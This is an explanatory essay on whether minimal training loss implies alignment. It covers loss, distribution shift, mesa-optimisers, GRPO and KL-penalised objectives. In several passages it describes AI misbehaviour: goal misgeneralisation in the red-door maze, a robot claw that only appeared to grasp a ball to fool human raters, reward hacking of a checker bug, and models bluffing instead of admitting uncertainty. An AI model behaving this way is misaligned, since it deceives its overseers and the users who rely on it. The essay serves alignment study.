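# Zero training loss and alignment with the training objective

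## Loss, its minimum and the data it is measured on

Training loss is a number that measures how badly a machine-learning model does on the examples it learns from, and training adjusts the model to reduce that number. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, often argue about the ideal case, in which the loss falls as low as it can go. We need a few technical concepts to distinguish the several ideas combined in the expectation that a model with minimal loss will do exactly what its developers trained it for in every situation.

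### Models, losses and rewards

The models discussed here are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The network takes an input, such as a photograph or a question, and each layer transforms it until the last one produces an output. An algorithm sets the weights, rather than a person. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the algorithm adjusts the connections when the model makes mistakes so that the model does better.

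A loss function takes a model's output and the right answer and returns a number that is larger the worse the output is. For a model that estimates house prices, the loss might be the squared difference between the estimate and the actual price. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and its loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and about 0.69 when it is one half, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

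Gradient descent is the usual way of lowering the loss. For every weight, the algorithm works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves all the weights a short step in the downhill direction:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its slope with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ for the step size. Training repeats this update many times, using a new small batch of examples at each step.

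Some tasks have no list of right answers. In reinforcement learning, the model acts in an environment, such as a game or a computer terminal, and receives a reward, a number that is higher the better it did. The model's policy is the rule that determines what it does given what it observes. A reward is a loss with the opposite sign, so "training objective" can mean either the loss that developers minimise or the reward that they maximise. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, assume that developers will build advanced AI by first training a large network to minimise a loss on raw data, then tuning it through reinforcement learning with a reward based on human feedback.

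### One loss function, three averages

A loss function scores one output at a time. To score a whole model, one has to average over many inputs, and the result depends on which inputs go into the average. Write $f$ for the model, $\ell$ for the loss function, and $(x_i, y_i)$ for the $i$-th of $n$ training examples, an input with its right answer. The training loss is the plain average over those examples:

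$$L_{\text{train}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The examples came from somewhere. The training distribution, $P$, is that source, including how often each kind of input turns up in it. The population loss is the loss one should expect on fresh examples from the same source:

$$L_{\text{pop}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia use this name for it, alongside "risk". *Generalization*, a chapter of the open textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calls it the generalisation error, the average error over an endless stream of further examples. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody has a formula for $P$. Developers estimate it by testing the finished model on examples held back from training.

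Then people start to use the model, and the inputs come from a different source, the deployment distribution $Q$:

$$L_{\text{dep}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

Any difference between $P$ and $Q$ is a distribution shift. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* distinguishes several types. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule for the right answer stays the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is tested on cartoons of them. In concept shift, the rule changes. For example, the diagnostic criteria for a mental illness can change over decades.

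A low average loss on one set of data does not guarantee a low average loss on another. The textbook's example is a student who prepares for an exam by memorising the answers to every past paper. She can answer any repeated question but may fail on new ones. A simple method called 1-nearest-neighbour memorises in the same way. It stores the whole training set and gives each new input the answer of the closest stored example. Its training error is zero on any data and therefore doesn't indicate how well it will do on new inputs. It may still do well if its measure of closeness suits the task. The same concern applies to large networks because, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*, they can typically fit every training example in a classification task, even in datasets of millions.

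The lowest possible loss need not be zero. Suppose a source of text continues a certain sentence with "tea" half the time and "coffee" the other half. The best possible predictor gives each word probability one half, and its loss is about 0.69 every time. Excess loss is the gap between a model's loss and this minimum, so a model can have zero excess loss while its population loss is well above zero. Now suppose the sentence occurs once in the training set, followed by "tea". A model can bring its training loss on that example to zero by treating "tea" as certain, but its loss will then be infinite on the half of fresh examples of the sentence that continue with "coffee". The model with the lowest training loss can therefore differ from the model with the lowest population loss.

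### The red door

Held-out examples expose a model that scores perfectly only because it memorised its training data, but they do not expose a different kind of failure. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example, in which an agent learns to navigate mazes by reinforcement learning. Its reward is 1 if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. A second reward, 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise, would agree with the first in every case on the training mazes, provided that nothing except the doors is red (a condition the paper leaves implicit). An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things therefore earn identical, perfect scores on these mazes.

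Next, put both agents in a maze where the door is blue and some red objects lie about. One walks to the door. The other walks, just as efficiently, to a red object. If the loss is 1 minus the reward, so that 0 is perfect, and each agent stops when it gets where it was heading, their losses look like this, with an agent that merely replays memorised routes for comparison:

| Policy | Training mazes | Fresh mazes from the same source | Mazes with a blue door and red objects |
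|---|---|---|---|
| Replay memorised routes | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Go to something red | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to the door | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The red-seeking agent has zero population loss (middle column) as well as zero training loss. Neither held-out mazes nor a million more training mazes will reveal the problem if they come from the same source. This is a covariate shift, because the inputs change between training and deployment while the scoring rule stays the same. The University of British Columbia notes make the same observation about linear models, where predictors that agree everywhere on one distribution can differ widely on another.

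The red-seeking agent is also competent. Hubinger and colleagues add in a footnote that an agent might instead fail to generalise at all and reach nothing in the new maze. Ngo and colleagues call that capability misgeneralisation, and they use goal misgeneralisation for an agent that stays skilful but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In a maze the difference hardly matters, since the reward is 0 either way. It might matter a good deal with a more powerful system, because a competent agent with the wrong goal achieves things nobody intended, while an incompetent one mostly gets nothing done.

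Developers can create problems like the maze's red doors by accident. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, and the detector had learned the texture. The book also describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had plenty of samples from patients but few from healthy men, so it collected those from university students. A classifier could easily have told the groups apart by age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease. Neither system had a goal in any interesting sense, but in both cases, as in the maze, two features coincide throughout the training data, and the loss does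 not distinguish a model that uses one from a model that uses the other.

### Perfect record, perfect behaviour, and trying

With the maze in hand, three claims that people often run together come apart.

The weakest claim is that the model scores perfectly on its training data. This claim covers a finite list of past inputs, and anyone with the training log can check it. It is true of all three policies in the table.

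A much stronger claim is that the model would score perfectly in every situation, including those it did not train on. Such a model is an exact optimiser of the training objective. Only the door-seeking policy could be one, and nobody could establish from a finite log that it is, because the claim covers mazes that have not been built yet.

The remaining claim, that the model is trying to score well, is about what happens inside the model. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. A bottle cap's designer searched through possible shapes for one that would keep water in a bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for or pursue anything. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that do well on an objective it represents explicitly, and they call a trained model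 that does this a mesa-optimiser. Two systems can behave identically even if only one of them is an optimiser in this sense.

A system can succeed without trying, or try and fail. Simple rules suffice to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a program that follows them scores as well as possible in every position without trying to do anything. An agent trying to reach the nearest door might plan its route, mistake the blue door for a painted wall, and get no reward. Because training scores a model by its outputs, the loss does not directly constrain what the model is trying to do. Hubinger and colleagues make this point about current methods generally. These methods select a model for how its behaviour scores on the training data, so they select any objective the model may have only indirectly, through that behaviour.

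### Aligned with the objective, or with people

So far the training objective, reaching the door, has been what everyone wanted. Often, though, the objective is a flawed stand-in for what people want. A model is aligned with the training objective if it does what scores best on that objective, on new inputs as well as old ones. Such a model can still fail to be aligned with what people want, which requires doing what its developers and users meant.

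*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyzes exam-style grading, which awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with no information about a stranger's birthday can guess a date and be right about one time in 365, for an expected score of roughly 0.003, while "I don't know" scores 0. Under this grading, "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the question and whatever the model knows. The paper compares an honest Model A, which signals when it is unsure, with a Model B that is similar except that it always guesses. Model B scores higher, but most people would prefer Model A, particularly for a question about a drug dose.

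Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. That alone does not prove that grading causes models to guess, and the paper's formal argument concerns test scores, which are not necessarily training objectives. But nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as either right or wrong, and developers want their models to do well on benchmarks. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) extends the point to training, where rewarding only correctness can encourage guessing. It proposes adding a second term to the reward to penalise high confidence in a wrong answer and low confidence in a right one.

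Kalai and colleagues propose changing the tests instead, by announcing a confidence threshold and subtracting points for errors. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and "I don't know" still earns 0, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90 per cent sure. The best policy for a model with the same knowledge is now different and more honest. The fault in Model B's case therefore lies with the scoring, since Model B was already doing the best it could by the score it had. Under right-or-wrong grading, even a perfectly honest model would appear to have room for improvement, and further training would push it towards bluffing.

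Human judgement does not reliably prevent this. Ngo and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people rewarded a simulated robot claw for grasping a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball, and it received the reward.

The red-seeking agent failed to learn a sound training objective, while the guessing model does what a flawed objective favours. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the term "specification gaming" for misbehaviour caused by a flawed specification, and "goal misgeneralisation" for a learned goal that fits the training data but goes wrong in new situations. A better reward would have fixed the guessing model but not the maze agent, which needed some blue doors in its training data.

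### From zero loss to an aligned model

The question, then, is this: if a model reaches the lowest possible loss on its training data, what else must be true before anyone can conclude that it will do what people want on inputs it has never met? An argument from zero loss to an aligned model has to get through these steps:

1. Training really does bring the loss down to its minimum, and does not stall somewhere above it.
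2. The low loss carries over from the training examples to fresh examples from the same source. An agent that replays memorised routes fails here.
3. It carries over again to the deployment distribution, where the inputs may differ in kind or in frequency. The red-seeking agent fails here.
4. If the model has a goal of its own, that goal agrees with the training objective in general, and not merely in the situations where training or testing has compared them.
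5. The objective is one that a model cannot fully satisfy without trying to do what people want, a property called outer alignment at optimum. Right-or-wrong grading fails here, however well the model learns it.

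## Whether training reaches the minimum

An argument that assumes zero training loss applies only if training reaches it. Image classifiers reach it easily. For language models, zero is the wrong target because the lowest achievable loss on fresh text is well above it. Reinforcement learning can stop far from the highest reward, and when the objective includes a common penalty term, its optimum is not the highest reward.

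### Fitting every label

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how easily a large network can fit its training labels. They took CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave every training photograph a random label, so that one frog might count as a truck and the next as a ship. Then they trained ordinary image networks on the result. With the usual precautions against overfitting switched off, the accuracies were:

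| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | true | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing would get about 10 per cent of the test images right. The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly, taking only a small constant factor longer than they took to learn the real ones. On ImageNet, with about a million images and 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels without being tuned for them.

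Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can give any labels to $n$ different inputs of $d$ numbers each. The network uses $d$ weights to project the inputs onto a line at points $z_1 < z_2 < \dots < z_n$. Its output is $\sum_j w_j \max(z - b_j, 0)$, where the thresholds satisfy $b_1 < z_1 < b_2 < z_2 < \dots < b_n < z_n$. At $z_1$ only the first unit is active, so $w_1$ alone sets the output. At $z_2$ the second unit is also active, so $w_2$ can bring the output to the second label without changing the output at $z_1$. Each later weight fits one more label in the same way.

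A classifier with perfect accuracy still has a loss above zero. Suppose a ten-class network scores the right class higher than each of the others by a margin $m$. Its logarithmic loss is then $\ln(1 + 9e^{-m})$, which is about 0.0004 for $m = 10$ and 0.00000002 for $m = 20$. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles the margin, so the loss can always fall further. No finite weights bring it to exactly zero, so "zero loss" for such a classifier means a limit that training approaches.

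The same network, trained by the same procedure, fit both the true labels and the random ones perfectly, but its test accuracy was 86 per cent in the first case and 10 per cent in the second. Theorists had expected it to fail on random labels, with high training error. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, that should have happened if such networks were in effect limited to simple rules. Low training loss therefore wasn't what made the network generalise when trained on true labels. The later section on how training chooses among models that fit discusses what did.

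Zhang and colleagues also gave random labels to only some of the images. The networks fitted the training labels perfectly whatever the share of random labels, but test error rose steadily towards the level of random guessing as that share grew. So a classifier that reaches zero loss on a real dataset with some labelling mistakes has learned those mistakes too.

### The entropy floor

Mistakes aside, most images have one right label. Text often has no single right continuation, as with "tea" and "coffee" earlier, so a language model's population loss has a floor above zero. Let $p(y)$ be the true probability that the next piece of text is $y$, and $q(y)$ the model's estimate. The expected loss is

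$$-\sum_y p(y)\ln q(y) = \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)}_{\text{entropy of } p} + \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\text{KL divergence of } q \text{ from } p}$$

Entropy measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is never negative and is zero only when $q = p$, so it is the excess loss. For a fair coin, the entropy is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

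On the training data a model can do better than that by memorising. Take a training set of many different sentences, each followed by the result of one coin flip. A large enough network can learn which result followed which sentence and predict it with confidence $c$. Its training loss is $-\ln c$. On the same sentences with the coin flipped again, its expected loss is $-\tfrac12\ln c - \tfrac12\ln(1-c)$:

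| Confidence in the memorised result | Training loss | Population loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1.204 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 2.308 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 3.454 |

Each row has a lower training loss than the row above and does worse on fresh data. A model that reaches zero training loss on noisy text has therefore memorised that text and moved away from the population optimum.

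It is hard to say how close real language models come to the minimum loss, because nobody knows the entropy of human writing. In pretraining, the long first stage on raw text, developers usually train a model on most passages only once or a few times. The loss on each new batch is therefore close to the loss on unseen text, and it stays well above zero, as it should. Memorisation is a greater concern in fine-tuning, where developers train on a smaller set of examples, often repeatedly.

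*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that lowering the logarithmic loss is always the right aim in fine-tuning. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, on worked solutions to maths problems. Its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 14.97 to 17.00 per cent with the logarithmic loss, but to 32.75 per cent with the loss $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the next piece of text in the solution. The logarithmic loss puts heavy weight on pieces with low probability, and in a long solution many of those may be arbitrary choices of wording. Consistent with this explanation, accuracy reached 32.04 per cent when they kept the logarithmic loss but ignored every piece with a probability below 0.2.

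The advantage disappears when the model knows little about the task beforehand. On puzzles about large letters drawn with text characters, Qwen2.5-7B got 35.20 per cent exactly right after training with the logarithmic loss, and none after training with $1-p$. None of these runs tests a model at zero training loss, but they show that the choice of loss affects performance. The choice also changes which model minimises the loss. If one continuation follows 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, the logarithmic loss is lowest for a model that assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while the expected value of $1-p$ is lowest for a model that assigns the more common one a probability of 1.

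### When every attempt earns the same reward

Much of the reinforcement learning on language models uses tasks with an automatic checker, such as maths problems with known answers. In a standard method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same prompt several times, and the checker gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and the others less likely. If all the attempts earn the same reward, every difference from the average is zero, and the reward has no effect on the weights.

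Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the size of the update exactly. If $k$ of $G$ attempts are right, the first update on that prompt is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-\big)$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in which to move the weights to make the right attempts more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the wrong ones. With eight attempts the factor in front is 0.5 when four are right, 0.33 when seven are, and 0 when all eight are. If the model solves the prompt with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts agree with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For $G = 8$ this is under 1 per cent at $p = 0.5$, 66 per cent at $p = 0.95$ and 92 per cent at $p = 0.99$. The signal thins out as the model nears a perfect score, while it still fails now and then.

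The update does not depend on why the attempts earned their reward. Eight sound proofs give a zero update, and so do eight lucky guesses or eight answers that exploit the same bug in the checker (reward hacking, which a later section covers). Once a model exploits the bug in every attempt, the reward creates no pressure to stop during further training on that prompt.

Unanimous groups are common. Bay and Yearick used the logged success rates of a fixed model, Llama-3.1-8B, which had attempted each of the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math set 64 times. They calculated that 44 per cent of groups of eight would give no signal. Larger groups help only up to a point, because the model had solved 7.2 per cent of the problems every time and 4.0 per cent never. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) reports that 3,282 of 20,832 groups, or 15.75 per cent, were unanimous in an actual training run for a model that rates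 image quality.

*DAPO* (2025) found that the number of prompts with all attempts correct kept rising during training. It discarded groups whose attempts all got the same score and sampled more prompts until the batch was full. In the image-quality project, the same method removed all such groups but needed 1.87 times as many samples, which the researchers decided was too many. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) permanently drop any prompt that the model solves at least 90 per cent of the time. This improved the pass rate that their runs were approaching, but it also means that training no longer pushes the reward on those prompts up to 1.

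Even when one prompt produces a zero update, the model's weights still change through updates for other prompts and through any term in the objective besides the reward.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

One such term penalises the model for drifting away from the model it started as. *SVoT* (2026), a paper on spatial reasoning, writes GRPO with a penalty of this kind. Let $\pi_0(y|x)$ be the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi(y|x)$ the trained model's, $r(x,y)$ the reward, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. In its basic form, the objective to maximise for each prompt is

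$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

The second sum is again a KL divergence. To find the best policy, write $r$ as $\beta\ln e^{r/\beta}$ and move it inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

Now define $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which is just the number that makes the following probabilities add up to 1:

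$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Substituting gives $J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. Each of its probabilities is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward.

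Suppose an answer with reward 1 starts at probability 0.1, and the only alternative has reward 0. For $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is $e^2 \approx 7.39$, and the rewarded answer ends at $0.739/(0.739 + 0.9) \approx 0.45$. For $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$, and it ends at about 0.9996. With the stronger penalty, a policy that always earned the reward would do badly on the full objective:

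| Policy, with β = 0.5 | Probability of the rewarded answer | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Exact optimum | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Always give the rewarded answer | 1 | −0.15 |

A model that fully optimises this objective gives the unrewarded answer more than half the time, so it doesn't maximise reward even though nothing went wrong in its training.

Even at $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum depends heavily on the starting model. An answer that starts with a probability of one in a million reaches only about 2 per cent, and an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. Answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions, so a sound solution that starts out nine times as likely as a trick that fools the checker is still nine times as likely at the optimum.

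Two things limit how far this applies to real training. First, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the balance between reward and penalty, so its optimum wouldn't be exactly 0.45. With rewards of 0 and 1, right answers would still keep their proportions, because scaling their probabilities by the same factor raises the total with the smallest penalty. Second, large runs often have no such penalty. Khatri and colleagues leave it out and say that this is in line with other reports of large-scale training. Without it, any policy that always earns the top reward is optimal, however it divides its probability among the top answers.

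### A zero gradient is not a minimum

Gradient descent stops wherever the slope of the loss is zero. The slope is zero at the lowest point, the global minimum, but also at the bottom of a shallower valley (a local minimum), on a hilltop, and at a saddle point, which is a low point in some directions and a high point in others. In *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent*, Harris (2020) imagines two training runs that differ only in their initial weights. One settles at the global minimum and the other at a local minimum with a higher loss, and both end with a slope of zero. A third run, with a step size that never shrinks, circles the global minimum without settling.

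Harris went on to propose that gradient descent really minimises the size of the slope, and that the loss falls as a side effect. He later commented that the form he had given for this "true objective" was wrong. One problem with the proposal appears when the loss is $1 + \cos w$ and training starts at $w = 0.1$, close to the top of a hill, where the slope has a size of about 0.1. Gradient descent goes downhill, and the slope steepens to 1 halfway before it flattens out at the bottom. A process that minimised the slope would instead climb to the top, where the slope is also zero. Harris's distinction between a point where training stops and a point where the loss is lowest doesn't depend on the proposal.

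In reinforcement learning, the gradient can vanish even when the model always fails. Suppose a model's probability $p$ of solving a prompt is a sigmoid function of a single weight. The slope of its expected reward with respect to that weight is $p(1-p)$, which is zero both when the model always succeeds ($p = 1$) and when it always fails ($p = 0$).

A run can level off for milder versions of the same reason. *Frontier Learning* (2026) reports that standard methods stopped improving after roughly 100 to 200 steps on a task called DICE, while a method that continually picks problems at the edge of the model's ability improved for 500 steps and reached an accuracy of 71.8 ± 6.2 per cent. Better-chosen problems could therefore take a model past the point where the standard runs levelled off.

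### How close current training comes to its maximum reward

The largest open study of the matter is the one by Khatri and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time on it. They held back 1,000 prompts from their set of maths problems and measured the model's pass rate on them as training went on. The results follow an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

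$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start of training, $A$ is the level the curve approaches as training continues, $C$ is the computing power used, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount needed to get halfway from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ is the steepness of the curve. For a model with 8 billion weights, $A$ was 0.61, with an error margin of about 0.02. A model that always answered correctly would score 1.

That ceiling is specific to the model and recipe. In an earlier version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61 with no other change. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. Many runs never get near their ceilings. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the curve usually flattens only far beyond most training budgets, and that before then, a formula in which reward keeps growing with the logarithm of computing power also fits well.

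Newer training tasks leave even more room for improvement. *Tev* (2026) describes a collection of long computer tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that had not been trained on them, fully solved 3.2 per cent with one attempt at each. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 29 per cent of a sample of 92 tasks on the first try and 40 per cent within eight tries. On 26 of the tasks it never solved, it submitted an answer in at most 29 per cent of its attempts.

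A rising training reward may not bring much improvement on other tasks. *LegoEnv* (2026) trained the same Qwen model on 1,516 automatically checked environments. The model's pass rate on test tasks went from 37.6 per cent to between 38.3 and 41.3 per cent within 40 steps and then stayed in that range, while the training reward kept climbing. The gains over the starting model were not statistically significant. This looks like a milder reinforcement-learning counterpart of the coin-flip table, since the test results stopped improving but didn't get worse.

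None of these figures measures how a leading closed model performs on the tasks its own developer trains it on. Developers of such models do seem to be spending heavily to add tasks. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement-learning environments in the following year. If developers keep replacing the tasks a model has mastered with harder ones, the objective as a whole may never reach its maximum reward, even though individual prompts often will.

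### The Objective Satisfaction Assumption

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) make a general argument from such shortfalls. They call the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. Stated precisely, the assumption is that the trained model has the lowest population loss of any function. They think this is almost certainly false for every real system.

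Their case rests on a standard decomposition of the excess loss. Let $\hat f$ be the model that training produces, $f_n$ the one with the lowest training loss that the network could represent, $f_c$ the one with the lowest population loss that it could represent, and $f^*$ the best function of all. Then

$$L(\hat f) - L(f^*) = \underbrace{L(\hat f) - L(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation error}} + \underbrace{L(f_n) - L(f_c)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{L(f_c) - L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}$$

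where $L$ is always the population loss. Approximation error comes from the finite size of the network, estimation error from having only a sample of the data, and optimisation error from an algorithm that stops short of the minimum or ends up in the wrong valley. Maier and colleagues accept that the assumption would hold with an unlimited network, the true data distribution and unlimited computing power. Since real training has none of these, they argue, all three errors are above zero, and a single one is enough to sink the assumption.

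In the last step, they wrongly state that none of the three errors can be negative. The optimisation error is negative when stopping early leaves a model with a lower population loss than the training minimum would give. In the coin-flip example, suppose the network can represent confidences up to 0.99. The model with the lowest training loss then has a population loss of 2.308, so the estimation error is 1.615. If training stops while the model still outputs 0.5, the optimisation error is −1.615 and the excess loss is zero. Exact cancellation would be unlikely in a large model, so their conclusion about real systems probably stands, but it doesn't follow from the existence of the errors alone.

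The argument also doesn't estimate how far a model's loss is above the minimum. A model with an excess loss of one part in a million violates the assumption, and so does a useless model. On a small enough task the assumption can be true, as it is for a program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe.

When training loss reaches its minimum, the optimisation error is zero, at least if the minimum is unique, but the other two errors can remain. Maier and colleagues define the population as what the model will encounter after deployment, so estimation error includes both chance error from a small sample and any distribution shift, such as the change from red doors to blue ones in the maze.

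Maier and colleagues then turn to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They draw on theorems about what happens to a true goal as an imperfect proxy for it is optimised ever harder. More optimisation keeps helping if the gap between proxy and goal has rarer extremes than the goal itself, but the true goal starts to fall if extreme gaps are common enough by comparison. The proofs cover particular families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

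Maier and colleagues' expectation of large gaps is much more speculative than the claim that trained models are imperfect. They expect large gaps because human preferences have many dimensions that a proxy leaves out, which is reasonable but isn't a measurement. Their theorems also describe the limit of ever stronger optimisation, whereas the first half of the paper argues that training falls short of the optimum. They could reply that training can still raise the training score a very long way, as it did for the networks that fitted random labels. But by their own account nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can check which case a real system is in.

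## Whether a model at the minimum is an optimiser of the objective

Suppose a training run does reach the minimum, so that the model gets the best possible score on every training example. From that score we can infer what the model does on those examples, but not how it arrives at its answers, because programs that work in completely different ways can all get a perfect score.

### Three programs with the same loss

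In a simple game, two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player who leaves a multiple of four can always win by answering every move of $t$ stones with $4-t$. The training set consists of the 15 piles from 1 to 20 stones that are not multiples of four. For each of these, exactly one move keeps a forced win. The loss is 0 for that move and 1 for any other.

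A lookup table reaches zero loss by storing the right move for each of the 15 piles. A rule-based program reaches it by dividing the pile size by four and taking the remainder. A planner reaches it by searching through possible continuations, with winning as its explicit objective, until it finds a move after which the opponent cannot stop it from winning.

All three programs give the same 15 outputs, and training scores nothing else, so they have the same loss. New games separate them:

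| Program | Loss on the 15 training piles | Pile of 23 | Pile of 11, up to four stones a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0 | no stored move | 1 |
| Remainder rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Planner, told the new limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When players may take up to four stones, the winning move leaves a multiple of five, so the right move from 11 is to take one. The table and the rule both take three, which leaves eight. The opponent then takes three, leaving five, and wins from there. The planner does well because its objective is winning. A planner whose objective was to take the last stone would have had the same training record, but would play badly if the rules changed so that taking the last stone lost the game (a later section covers the goals a planner may have).

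As with tic-tac-toe, an exact optimiser need not plan. It could be a table that lists the right move for every pile and every limit. Hubinger and colleagues also warn against inferring much from a system acting as if it had an objective. Any object, even a bottle cap, acts as if it were maximising a score of 1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else.

Researchers would have to look inside the model to distinguish the planner from the complete table. This is difficult with a neural network because they can only partly interpret its workings. Hubinger and colleagues also admit that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimiser" to check those workings against, and they leave open whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent goal.

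### When training should produce a planner

A table covering every position is feasible for a small game, but chess has far too many positions. Hubinger and colleagues therefore ask which tasks and training methods favour a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself performs a search.

Diversity is the first thing they look at. They measure optimisation power in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has a total of $P$ bits to spend, and the environment has $N$ different instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a model that performs $x$ bits of search whenever it runs. The remaining $P - f(x)$ bits go into ready-made habits, and training has to spread them over all $N$ instances. Each instance then benefits from

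$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. The search term isn't divided by $N$, because the model can direct its whole search at the instance in front of it. The paper leaves $f$ unspecified. If $P = 100$ and, purely for illustration, $f(x) = x^2$, the best amount of search is $N/2$ bits, up to the 10 bits at which the budget runs out:

| Instances $N$ | Best amount of search $x$ | Bits per instance | Bits per instance without search |
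|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Search hardly helps with two instances, but with a hundred, a model without it gets almost nothing. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its result depends heavily on the assumption that every instance needs its own policy. That assumption fails in the stone game, where dividing the number of stones in the pile by one more than the limit and taking the remainder gives the right move for every pile and every limit. A trained model could therefore handle endlessly varied instances without searching.

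Training methods tend to be biased towards simple models, which might also favour a planner, because a short search procedure can replace a very long list of moves. In the paper's example, the turns through one long maze may take more space to write down than a general program for solving mazes. A training method with a strong enough bias towards short programs might then produce a general maze solver even if it trained the model on only that maze. A bias towards fast programs would work against a planner, since searching takes longer than following memorised moves.

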